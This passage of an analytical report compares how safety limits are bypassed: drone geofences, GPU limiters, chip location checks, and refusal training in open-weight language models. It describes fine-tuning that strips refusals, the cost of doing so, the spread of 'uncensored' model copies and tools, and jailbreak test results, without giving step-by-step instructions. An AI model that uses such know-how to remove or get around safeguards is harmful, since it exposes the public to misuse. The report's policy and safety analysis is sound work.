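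They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to train each model on to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the attacker needed about 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, against filtering with suppression. At the smallest size the increase was only threefold, which is encouraging for larger models. The side effects were modest, although the models also became somewhat worse at biology. But by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, retraining the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would cost only a few cents.

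| Safeguard | Largest model | Retraining that defeated it, or that it withstood | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (Dombrowski and colleagues) | 405 billion parameters | Defeated with 51 examples | Not reported |
| Filtered text (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Substantial resistance for up to 305 million tokens | $50 for one run |
| Filtered proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Defeated by retraining on the removed sequences | $47–79 |
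| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Defeated with 2.09 million tokens | A few cents |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tests. Filtering alone withstood 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but hundreds of millions in O'Brien and colleagues'. A likely reason is that a model learns to predict general medical prose much faster than it learns specific facts about pathogens.

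### Testing the worst case before release

If the owner can remove a model's refusals, testing it with its safeguards in place is a poor measure of what the owner could do with it. In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then measured the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The paper assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

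Retraining brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the safeguarded version had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. The retrained version was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's "High" capability level. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach this level. In the company's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold, on only one measure, by one point.

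OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The retrained version of gpt-oss did somewhat better overall than the other open models, but OpenAI had not retrained those in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much the release added.

Comparing a new model with existing open ones makes sense for a single release, since an attacker could already use the older ones. It is less reassuring over a series of releases, because each model might add only a little to the one before, yet together they could pass a level that no developer would have accepted in one step. The test also depends on the fine-tuning methods known at the time. If someone finds a better method later, the developer cannot withdraw the copies that people already have.

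OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet in the tests, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The partial cut evidently didn't have the effect that O'Brien and colleagues got by removing nearly all the relevant documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on the method, which is hard to judge because developers seldom publish the details.

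In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open models with the safeguards removed. The nearest successor to OpenAI's practice is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from November 2026 by Concordia AI and Z.AI. They call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before the release of a leading open-weight model. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, would itself have to follow this recommendation. Concordia AI and Z.AI also recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer has almost no way to reduce the risk after release.

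### The case for releasing weights

Developers who publish weights accept these risks because open weights have substantial benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to another company. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model to their needs when its developer has not. Concordia AI and Z.AI also point out that security teams can use open models to look for flaws in their own systems, and that open models reduce dependence on a few large companies. Much research on how models work internally requires access to the weights. Hossain and colleagues, for example, could compare 21 models under tampering only because the weights were public.

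*The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that keeping weights private doesn't fully solve the fine-tuning problem. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and researchers had shown by 2024 that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the open model Llama-2. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the training data, test the altered model and close the customer's account, none of which the publisher of an open model can do. These measures are imperfect, since some customers can disguise harmful data as harmless.

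Refusal training still has some value in an open model because most people use it unmodified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it says highly motivated attackers remain a concern. A distressed teenager who asks a downloaded model about poisons will probably get a refusal. DJI's geofence similarly worked best on pilots who weren't trying to get around it. The protection is weaker for a user who comes across a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

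Ordinary users can also lose the protection by accident. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to give harmful answers, with little loss of ability. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing, unless it tests them again before the public uses the model.

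## How a bypass spreads and what the vendor can do in reply

A safeguard that takes a team of experts a year to defeat still stops nearly all owners if each of them would need the same year. But if the team can turn its method into a program and share it, the safeguard may be useless within days. Both the time to first bypass and the time to easy bypass therefore matter. The first is how long it takes for anyone to defeat the safeguard, and the second is how long it takes until an ordinary owner can do so without special skills and at an affordable price.

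After someone first bypasses a safeguard, an easy bypass doesn't always follow. A university team found 16 flaws in DJI's later drones and reported them, and DJI fixed them, so apparently no one turned them into a tool for pilots. In 2017, by contrast, free versions of CopterSafe's modifications appeared only weeks after the press first reported on the paid ones.

### What a bypass costs each user

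Let *D* be the cost of discovering a bypass, *n* the number of users who share it, and *a* the cost of applying it to one unit. On average, each user pays

*D* / *n* + *a*

As the number of users grows, *D* / *n* shrinks and *a* stays the same, so the average cost approaches *a*, however expensive the discovery was.

The table applies this to four bypasses. Its figures are invented for illustration, except the $4,400. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent about that much on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

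| Bypass (illustrative) | *D* | *a* | Cost each, 1 unit | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, by software | $50,000 | $50 | $50,050 | $100 | $55 |
| Model with its refusals removed | $4,400 | $1 | $4,401 | $5.40 | $1.44 |
| Chip, by laboratory work on each one | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,020,000 | $21,000 | $20,100 |
| Chip, by software alone | $1,000,000 | $50 | $1,000,050 | $1,050 | $150 |

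The $50 represents about an hour of the owner's time and some risk of ruining the device, and the $1 represents a download. None of the figures includes the price of the hardware. The chip rows count chips rather than people because one smuggler may own thousands.

Almost nobody would spend $50,050 to fly a drone somewhere forbidden, but CopterSafe's customers paid more than $55 to do it. A model whose refusals someone has removed is even cheaper to use, because the user only has to copy it, whereas a pilot has to modify an aircraft.

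Sharing the method hardly helps others carry out the laboratory attack. Unlocking 10,000 chips this way would cost $201 million, so a project might well rent computing power instead. This attack is the best example in support of the argument that chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects.

But owners will choose the cheapest bypass. If a program can exploit a flaw in the chip's firmware, the cost of bypassing 10,000 chips falls to $1.5 million, and the chip follows the same pattern as the drone. A tamper-proof enclosure would not change that figure, because nobody would need to open it. The expensive row therefore applies only while every software route stays closed.

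The formula assumes that people share what they find. Drone hobbyists did, for money or on principle. A smuggling ring that found a firmware flaw would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would alert the manufacturer. The easy bypass might then come years after the first one, or never. But the manufacturer would not know there was anything to fix, and a ring with 1,000 chips would still pay only $1,050 per chip.

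Discovery can also cost nothing. When NVIDIA released the faulty driver that broke its mining limit, owners only had to download it.

### How quickly stripped models appear

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on August 14, 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Vonk reports that versions with the safeguards removed were online within days of the weights' release.

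Anthropic's own attempt to remove the safeguards took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, and it estimated that an experienced team would need about 600, or $1,200. The stripped model refused 2–12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, so most people would have to rent a machine to use a stripped copy, which is a real obstacle for a curious teenager but a small one for a criminal business.

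The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model, on October 24 and planned to publish its weights by November 4, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by November 11 someone was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The advertisement doesn't prove that the refusals are gone, but the short delay fits what happened with GLM-5.3.

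In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for models stripped of their safeguards and uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. They found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 copies for each original. Compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The people who strip models mostly leave compression to others, and three accounts made 52% of the copies.

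In late 2025, a new tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. Uploaders published about 89 new stripped originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removal can take just a few minutes, presumably on a small model, since GLM-5.3 took longer.

Yet the tool may not explain why stripped models became more widely used. Garcia and colleagues also counted 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Programmers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install a model with one command. If the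 rise and those improvements are connected, how soon bypass became easy depended more on convenient installation than on the difficulty of removing refusals.

These counts are approximate. Garcia and colleagues used an AI model to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. They also counted pages, and several pages may hold the same weights. Other counts also show rapid growth. According to Michigan Public, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped of safeguards by one common method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, using a slightly wider set of labels.

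Nobody knows how many people use stripped models, or how much harm they do with them. By October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) takes this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The observation counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and an attack planned on a private machine may leave no trace of which model the attacker used.

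### The two clocks compared

The table gives the earliest public date for each bypass. Someone may have managed it sooner without telling anyone.

| Limit | In force from | Time to first known bypass | Time to easy bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's GEO geofence | December 2015 | At most 18 months (June 2017); true date unknown | At most 18 months for paid modifications, 19 for free software |
| NVIDIA's mining limiter, original version | February 2021 | Less than 3 weeks, through NVIDIA's own driver | The same |
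| NVIDIA's mining limiter, repaired version | May 2021 | About 3 months, for 70% of full speed | About 3 months for 70%; just under 12 for full speed on most models |
| Refusals in GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | Days | Days, for anyone who can rent the hardware |
| Refusals in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November 2026, as planned | About a week, if the uploader's claim is true | The same |
| NVIDIA's location checks on AI chips | Requirement announced November 30, 2026; start date unknown | None reported; too new | Unknown |

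The repaired mining limiter held up best given its circumstances. Miners had a direct financial reason to defeat it, and thousands of them could share a bypass, but they still took almost a year to recover full speed on most cards. The geofence lasted longer, but nobody knows how many people were seriously trying to remove it before 2017.

For the mining limiter and the open-weight models, the first known bypass and a version that others could use appeared at almost the same time. Whoever first defeated the limit released a finished program or file, although they may have defeated it earlier without anyone else hearing of it. A long gap is more likely where a bypass takes skilled work on each unit. The table has no example of that because people are not yet known to have attacked a lock on any AI chip in this way.

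Failures are also more likely to be recorded than successes. Sellers advertise bypasses, and journalists write about them. They don't write about a pilot who sees a warning and goes home, or a company that keeps its chips where the export licence requires. A limit that nobody has defeated may never get an article. The table therefore can't show what share of limits fail, or how many people obeyed a limit before and after others broke it.

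This bias is less of a problem for refusal training, which Hossain and colleagues, among others, have tested systematically. Nobody has published a comparable test of location checks on chips, so the lack of reported bypasses is only weak evidence that those checks are secure, especially since a smuggler who had fooled one would want to keep that secret.

### Fixing products after sale

A vendor that learns of a bypass can fix the flaw, so that someone has to find a new one. This works only on devices that receive the fix and can't return to the old version. In 2017, modifiers could return DJI's drones to old firmware, and NVIDIA's fix for its mining limiter never reached cards it had already shipped. A fix works better on an AI chip with rollback protection, provided the owner installs the update.

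Owners need a reason to install firmware that closes a bypass. DJI's warranty did not cover damage from modifications, which matters to a hobbyist with a new drone but little to the buyer of a smuggled chip. Driver support may be a stronger incentive for AI chips. New AI software often needs a recent driver, and a manufacturer could write drivers that don't work with old firmware. The owner of an unlocked chip would then have to give up either the bypass or the new software. Cryptocurrency miners didn't face this choice because they used their cards for one calculation that never changed.

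A smuggler could still freeze the software at an old version, or try to alter the driver, which runs on the smuggler's own server. The drawbacks of freezing the software grow as new models and programs come out. Freezing may be acceptable for someone who wants to run one model for a year, but less so for a company trying to develop new ones.

Withdrawing a service also works best on owners who need it. DJI could cripple a drone that nobody had activated, and NVIDIA could stop vouching for a chip through its attestation service. A cloud company whose customers insist on attestation would then lose business, whereas a secret data centre has no such customers.

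An expiring licence can turn *a* into a recurring cost. If a chip works for five years and its owner has to deceive the regulator at every monthly renewal, perhaps with a false location, the owner must succeed 60 times. At $50 a time, that costs $3,000 per chip instead of $50, and every attempt is another chance of getting caught. But an owner who removes the licence check pays only once.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but this does nothing to the copies people already have.

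### What hosting platforms can remove

The developer can't change those copies, so attention has turned to the websites that distribute stripped models. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a stripped model isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. Security researchers also use such models, as do people who simply dislike refusals.

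In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had openly marketed it for cyberattacks. Other stripped models from the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could get by accepting conditions. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face, so one company may both run location checks on AI chips and decide which stripped models the largest sharing site will host.

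Taking down stripped copies can still be worthwhile even if some survive elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone. In terms of the formula, a user who can't find a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 has to spend something like $1,200 and do some skilled work instead of just downloading one, and many casual users would give up.

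The trade also depends heavily on a few accounts that make most of the compressed copies. Acting against them would affect far more of the supply than pursuing the accounts that strip models, which would be slow because there are more than 1,000 of them and most have published only one model. One of the three largest compressing accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but Garcia and colleagues say that its 936 compressed models survive as copies elsewhere. Other people could also take over the work, since compressing a model is routine.

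Image models offer some evidence about where removed files go. *Monet* (2026) identified 23,947 image models tailored for harmful services on eight hosting sites. One site tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, and a rival archive hosted about 62% of the models created that month. This looks like migration, as the study suggests, but only the last week of April came after the change, so some of the movement may have had another cause.

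*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied the making of fake nude images on the forum 4chan. Of the sexually explicit models to which users had posted working links, 98.7% were on a single archive that keeps models other sites have removed. The figure probably exaggerates the archive's importance, because links to deleted models no longer work and were not counted. It does show that a model often remains available after one host deletes it. The study recommends that platforms concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

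That would be difficult for language models, because a platform would have to judge a file's purpose before anyone had used it. It also would not stop people from stripping safeguards from models at home. The developer of the single-command tool told NPR he was already working to keep it available in case platforms took stripped models down.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded model file does not expire and needs nothing from its developer to run. If Z.AI deleted GLM-5.3 from every public website, existing copies would keep working and their owners could upload them again. Z.AI would have little legal basis to object, because it published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it.

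*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the developer's loss of control as permanent. It also notes that users benefit from this, since no provider can alter or discontinue a model they depend on. For example, a hospital that has tested a model for a medical task wants the model to stay exactly as it is. Any method of recalling weights would reduce that stability.

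Every request to a hosted model goes to a copy the developer controls, so a correction can apply to everyone's next request. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report ways around the cybersecurity safeguards of its hosted model Claude Fable 5, much as DJI's bug bounty did for drones. Unlike DJI, Anthropic doesn't have to persuade users to install the fix.

A hosted service can also give different customers different limits, which a downloaded model can't reliably do. Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen.

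The developer can even withdraw the whole model. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and disabled access within days after a US order restricted its use by foreign nationals. The withdrawal also affected legitimate users, and some cybersecurity experts thought it could backfire because defenders were using the model.

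Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of model directly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. None of the methods worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it competes with Z.AI and doesn't publish its own weights. But two of the three methods needed a kind of access that Anthropic's service doesn't give customers, and hosting a model has this advantage no matter who runs the tests.

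Hosting has limits too. The developer can't take back an answer that someone has already used, and a thief who copied the weights would have the same freedom as someone who downloaded an open model.

### A safer next release

The developer of an open-weight model can still change its next release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and simulated training tasks, while keeping general coding skills. If this worked, a copy stripped of its safeguards will attempt an attack when asked but will be worse at it than it would have been without the filtering. It is uncertain how much worse, because offensive and defensive skills overlap so much.

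The older models are still available. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and an attacker who is dissatisfied with K3.1 Pro can use K3 or GLM-5.3 instead. A safer release therefore avoids adding to the existing danger but doesn't reduce it, and its value grows as the older models fall behind newer ones.

Open-weight models may fall behind fairly quickly. AISI found that the leading ones in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. At that pace, today's most dangerous open model will look weak within a year or two, and defenders with access to stronger closed models will have had time to repair many of the flaws it can find. But attackers can choose among all published models, so much of what Moonshot gained could be undone if one leading developer releases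 a more capable model without similar precautions.

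## Who sets the limit and who can withdraw it

After pilots had spent years looking for ways around DJI's no-fly zones, DJI removed the zones with an app update. No US law had required them, so the company didn't need permission. The US Congress is now close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, which would mean NVIDIA couldn't choose to remove them as DJI did with its zones.

### How DJI ended its no-fly zones

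DJI made the change country by country. It began in January 2024 with the United Kingdom and with EU countries whose official maps of drone zones met existing technical standards, such as Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025. The American change took effect on January 13, 2025. Pilots had to connect the flight app to the internet and accept an update that replaced DJI's map with data from the FAA. Former restricted zones became enhanced warning zones, where the pilot gets an alert and can dismiss it.

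Half of the detections in the 2018 Tampa survey were in enhanced warning zones, so the survey gives little reason to think that a warning users can dismiss keeps many people out.

One of DJI's reasons was that aviation authorities had by then drawn their own zones and begun enforcing them. Using the official data also addressed the old complaint that DJI's zones did not match the law. A pilot who needs permission now gets it from the FAA and does not need DJI's approval as well. The company described this as returning control to the operator, who is legally responsible for the flight.

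Its other main reason was Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity, its position and that of its pilot or take-off point. The FAA began enforcing its Remote ID rule in March 2024. A geofence is meant to prevent forbidden flights, while Remote ID allows them and helps the police find the pilot. This suits a fire department or film crew with permission to fly, because software doesn't have to determine in advance whether the flight is lawful.

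Identifying a pilot through Remote ID after a collision doesn't undo it. Remote ID deters people who know they are breaking a rule and expect someone to trace them. DJI designed its 2015 system for beginners, who now have only the warning to stop them. The American rule also exempts most recreational drones under 250 grams. Moore wrote in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that Remote ID lets the authorities investigate violations "theoretically, at least".

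Some people suspected that DJI had dropped the American zones in retaliation, because its announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department published a notice that could lead to a ban on its drones. DJI denied any political motive and said it had long planned the change. The European changes began a year earlier, which supports DJI's account. They don't explain why DJI chose that week, but the company had little to gain by annoying American regulators while they were considering a ban.

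The timing looked worse because a DJI drone had just hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. According to Moore, the aircraft's path seems to have stayed outside the FAA's temporary restrictions for the fires. If so, even a fully updated geofence would probably have let the drone fly there, so the accident is weak evidence either for or against the old system.

The best-informed critic was Brendan Schulman, who had defended the geofence in 2017 as the company's head of policy and had since left. In January 2025 he wrote on X that the change was a remarkable shift in safety strategy and could have enormous effects among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. He said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. The public records don't allow a good estimate of how much, but Schulman may have seen internal data. The pilots he was worried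 about are also the ones Remote ID helps least.

### NVIDIA under pressure from two governments

Unlike DJI, which started with a lock and later removed it, NVIDIA at first resisted even a location check and now requires one from some of its customers.

When sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device or control it) in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. Transformer reported that the American tracking proposals appeared to have fuelled the Chinese concerns.

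NVIDIA replied in August that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have any. It argued that a secret control built into hardware is a flaw because hackers could find it too. Some people had pointed to the function that lets owners find or erase a lost phone, and NVIDIA answered that this is optional software under the user's control. The distinction is sound, because phone tracking serves the phone's owner while an export check serves someone else. But it is mainly an argument against a lock that can disable the chip. A chip that answers a timed message doesn't give anyone the power to switch it off, and Transformer noted that neither the bill nor delay-based verification requires a kill switch or a backdoor.

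The commercial worry was that foreign customers would not care about the difference. If they suspected that American chips sent information to the US government, some might buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, even though its chips were less capable.

The chip industry's public objections mostly concerned cost and feasibility. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA opposed the bill, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

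Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of what NVIDIA said in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, Foster said the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants people to think his bill is practical, but his account is still believable because NVIDIA had already released Fleet Intelligence by then. The SIA also speaks for companies that may find tracking harder than NVIDIA does, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

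NVIDIA kept lobbying in the meantime. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that NVIDIA and its rival AMD were asking the Trump administration to remove or soften chip export provisions in the annual defence bill. Two months later, NVIDIA announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3, three days after the announcement, Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

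A company that adopts a safeguard just as Congress prepares to require one may simply want to influence the law's content. NVIDIA could relax its requirement if the bill failed, much as DJI dropped its zones. The sequence suggests that the prospect of a law did more to change NVIDIA's position than any technical discovery, though smuggling investigations also put pressure on the company.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

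The bill has strong support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In June, its Republican sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives most duties to the Secretary of Commerce, who would write the rules for companies. The table shows the deadlines.

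| Time after enactment | Duty or power of the Secretary | Date if the Act becomes law in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs | December 2026 |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms the department plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips | December 2027 |
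| 2 years | Report on stronger mechanisms, then again each year for three years | December 2028 for the first report |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary thinks them appropriate | December 2030 at the latest, for the first assessment |

The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". That means any country under an American arms embargo, which includes China, and any other country the Secretary names. The rules would cover chips for AI data centres, but only abroad. Four kinds of mechanism would count:

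- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them continuously or from another organization the Secretary considers reliable;
- delay-based location checks through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

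The Secretary could therefore satisfy the Act without timing a signal, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to prepare for them. The text doesn't prevent surprise inspections, so whether smugglers get advance notice would depend on the regulations.

CAIS Action Fund reads the clause as a ban on kill switches, but it provides only that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch or geofence. It is less clear whether the Secretary could choose to require one, especially since the same passage leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched. A court might well read the clause as a ban, given what its supporters say about it, but a legislator who wanted a ban could write a much plainer sentence.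 The passage also provides that the Act does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip.

Earlier drafts show why critics were suspicious. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, the original bill would have had the government assess additional mechanisms that could check what a chip was computing, slow it down or shut it off. The center also argued that compulsory mechanisms could introduce new security flaws. The June version would require the Secretary to examine that risk and prioritize reducing it when developing any stronger requirements. The studies would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, which matters because a bypass may be easy to copy.

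The bill has also become less demanding. Rehman found that the deadline for the first mechanisms rose from 180 days in the May 2025 version to a year in the committee's text, and suspects industry pressure. The June version loosened other provisions. The committee's text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only so far as it is consistent with the department's own recommendations. The committee's text also required the final rule to make companies report chips that failed a check or showed signs of tampering, while the June text lists this as something the rule "may include".

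The Secretary could also waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative justification.

Chip companies could find it easier to export if the system worked. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The June version asks the department to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with a security mechanism. This gives NVIDIA a commercial reason to accept checks, whereas no one has shown that geofencing helped DJI sell more drones.

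### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

In July 2026, Senator Banks' office relayed a report that Senate leaders would add the Act and two other chip bills to their version of the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan over disruption to supply chains and did not mention backdoors (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

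Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly signalled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed and that leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. The final text was not yet public and may differ from Huizenga's June version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law soon if it stays in the bill.

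Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before a chip could connect. NVIDIA's objections to kill switches would apply much more directly to this requirement than they do to a location check.

### The duties of open-weight developers

Laws on AI models mostly concern what a developer does before and around release. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate the risks. Publishing the weights exempts developers of less powerful models from some of the Act's paperwork, but it doesn't exempt anyone from these duties.

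By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters (10^25 / (6 × 15 × 10^12)). The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so it would fall below the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only the parameters used.

The Act does not require refusal training, nor does it require safeguards to survive modification. But a developer would have some trouble arguing that it had mitigated a serious risk with a safeguard that costs about $14 to remove. A regulator could reasonably ask for data filtering, or for tests on a version of the model whose safeguards the developer had removed.

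The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though this would not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

The person who removes the refusals will usually fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. The retraining in the earlier example used less than a millionth of the original computation.

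California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. The developer chooses most of what goes into the framework and can revise it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it a little harder to drop a safeguard quietly, but a developer could still withdraw one, roughly as DJI did in January 2025.

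Licences can bind the user as well, though many don't. Z.AI's MIT licence for GLM-5.3 does not require users to keep the refusals. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures. This gives Meta grounds to complain to a website that hosts a copy with the safety measures removed, but is of little use against someone who removes them privately.

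### Customers, governments and liability

DJI's limits restricted its own customers, but the main beneficiaries were airline passengers who had never bought anything from the company. DJI had to run an unlocking service, answer pilots' complaints and fix bypasses. Once regulators had their own system, DJI had little reason to keep funding this work.

NVIDIA's honest customers have less to complain about, because a location check doesn't interrupt a data centre's work, although it may worry those who don't want an American company collecting information about their machines. NVIDIA also seems to have less to lose in China than it did in 2025. According to Faisal, it has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though sales of less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

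Companies that publish weights attract users partly by letting them modify the model. Making a model much harder to fine-tune would hinder legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants to adapt it, as well as criminals. Filtering out a narrow subject would affect fewer users, because most never ask about it.

The companies' relationships with governments also differ. DJI is a Chinese company, and its geofence protected American airspace while American officials were considering a ban on its products. Those officials could hardly base a safety policy on the goodwill of a company they distrusted. NVIDIA answers to the government that wants the limit, and that government can punish it for not cooperating. China's position is more like America's with DJI, since it must decide whether to trust equipment that a company from a rival country can update. The leading open-weight developers are mostly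 Chinese, and a Californian or European regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in its jurisdiction.

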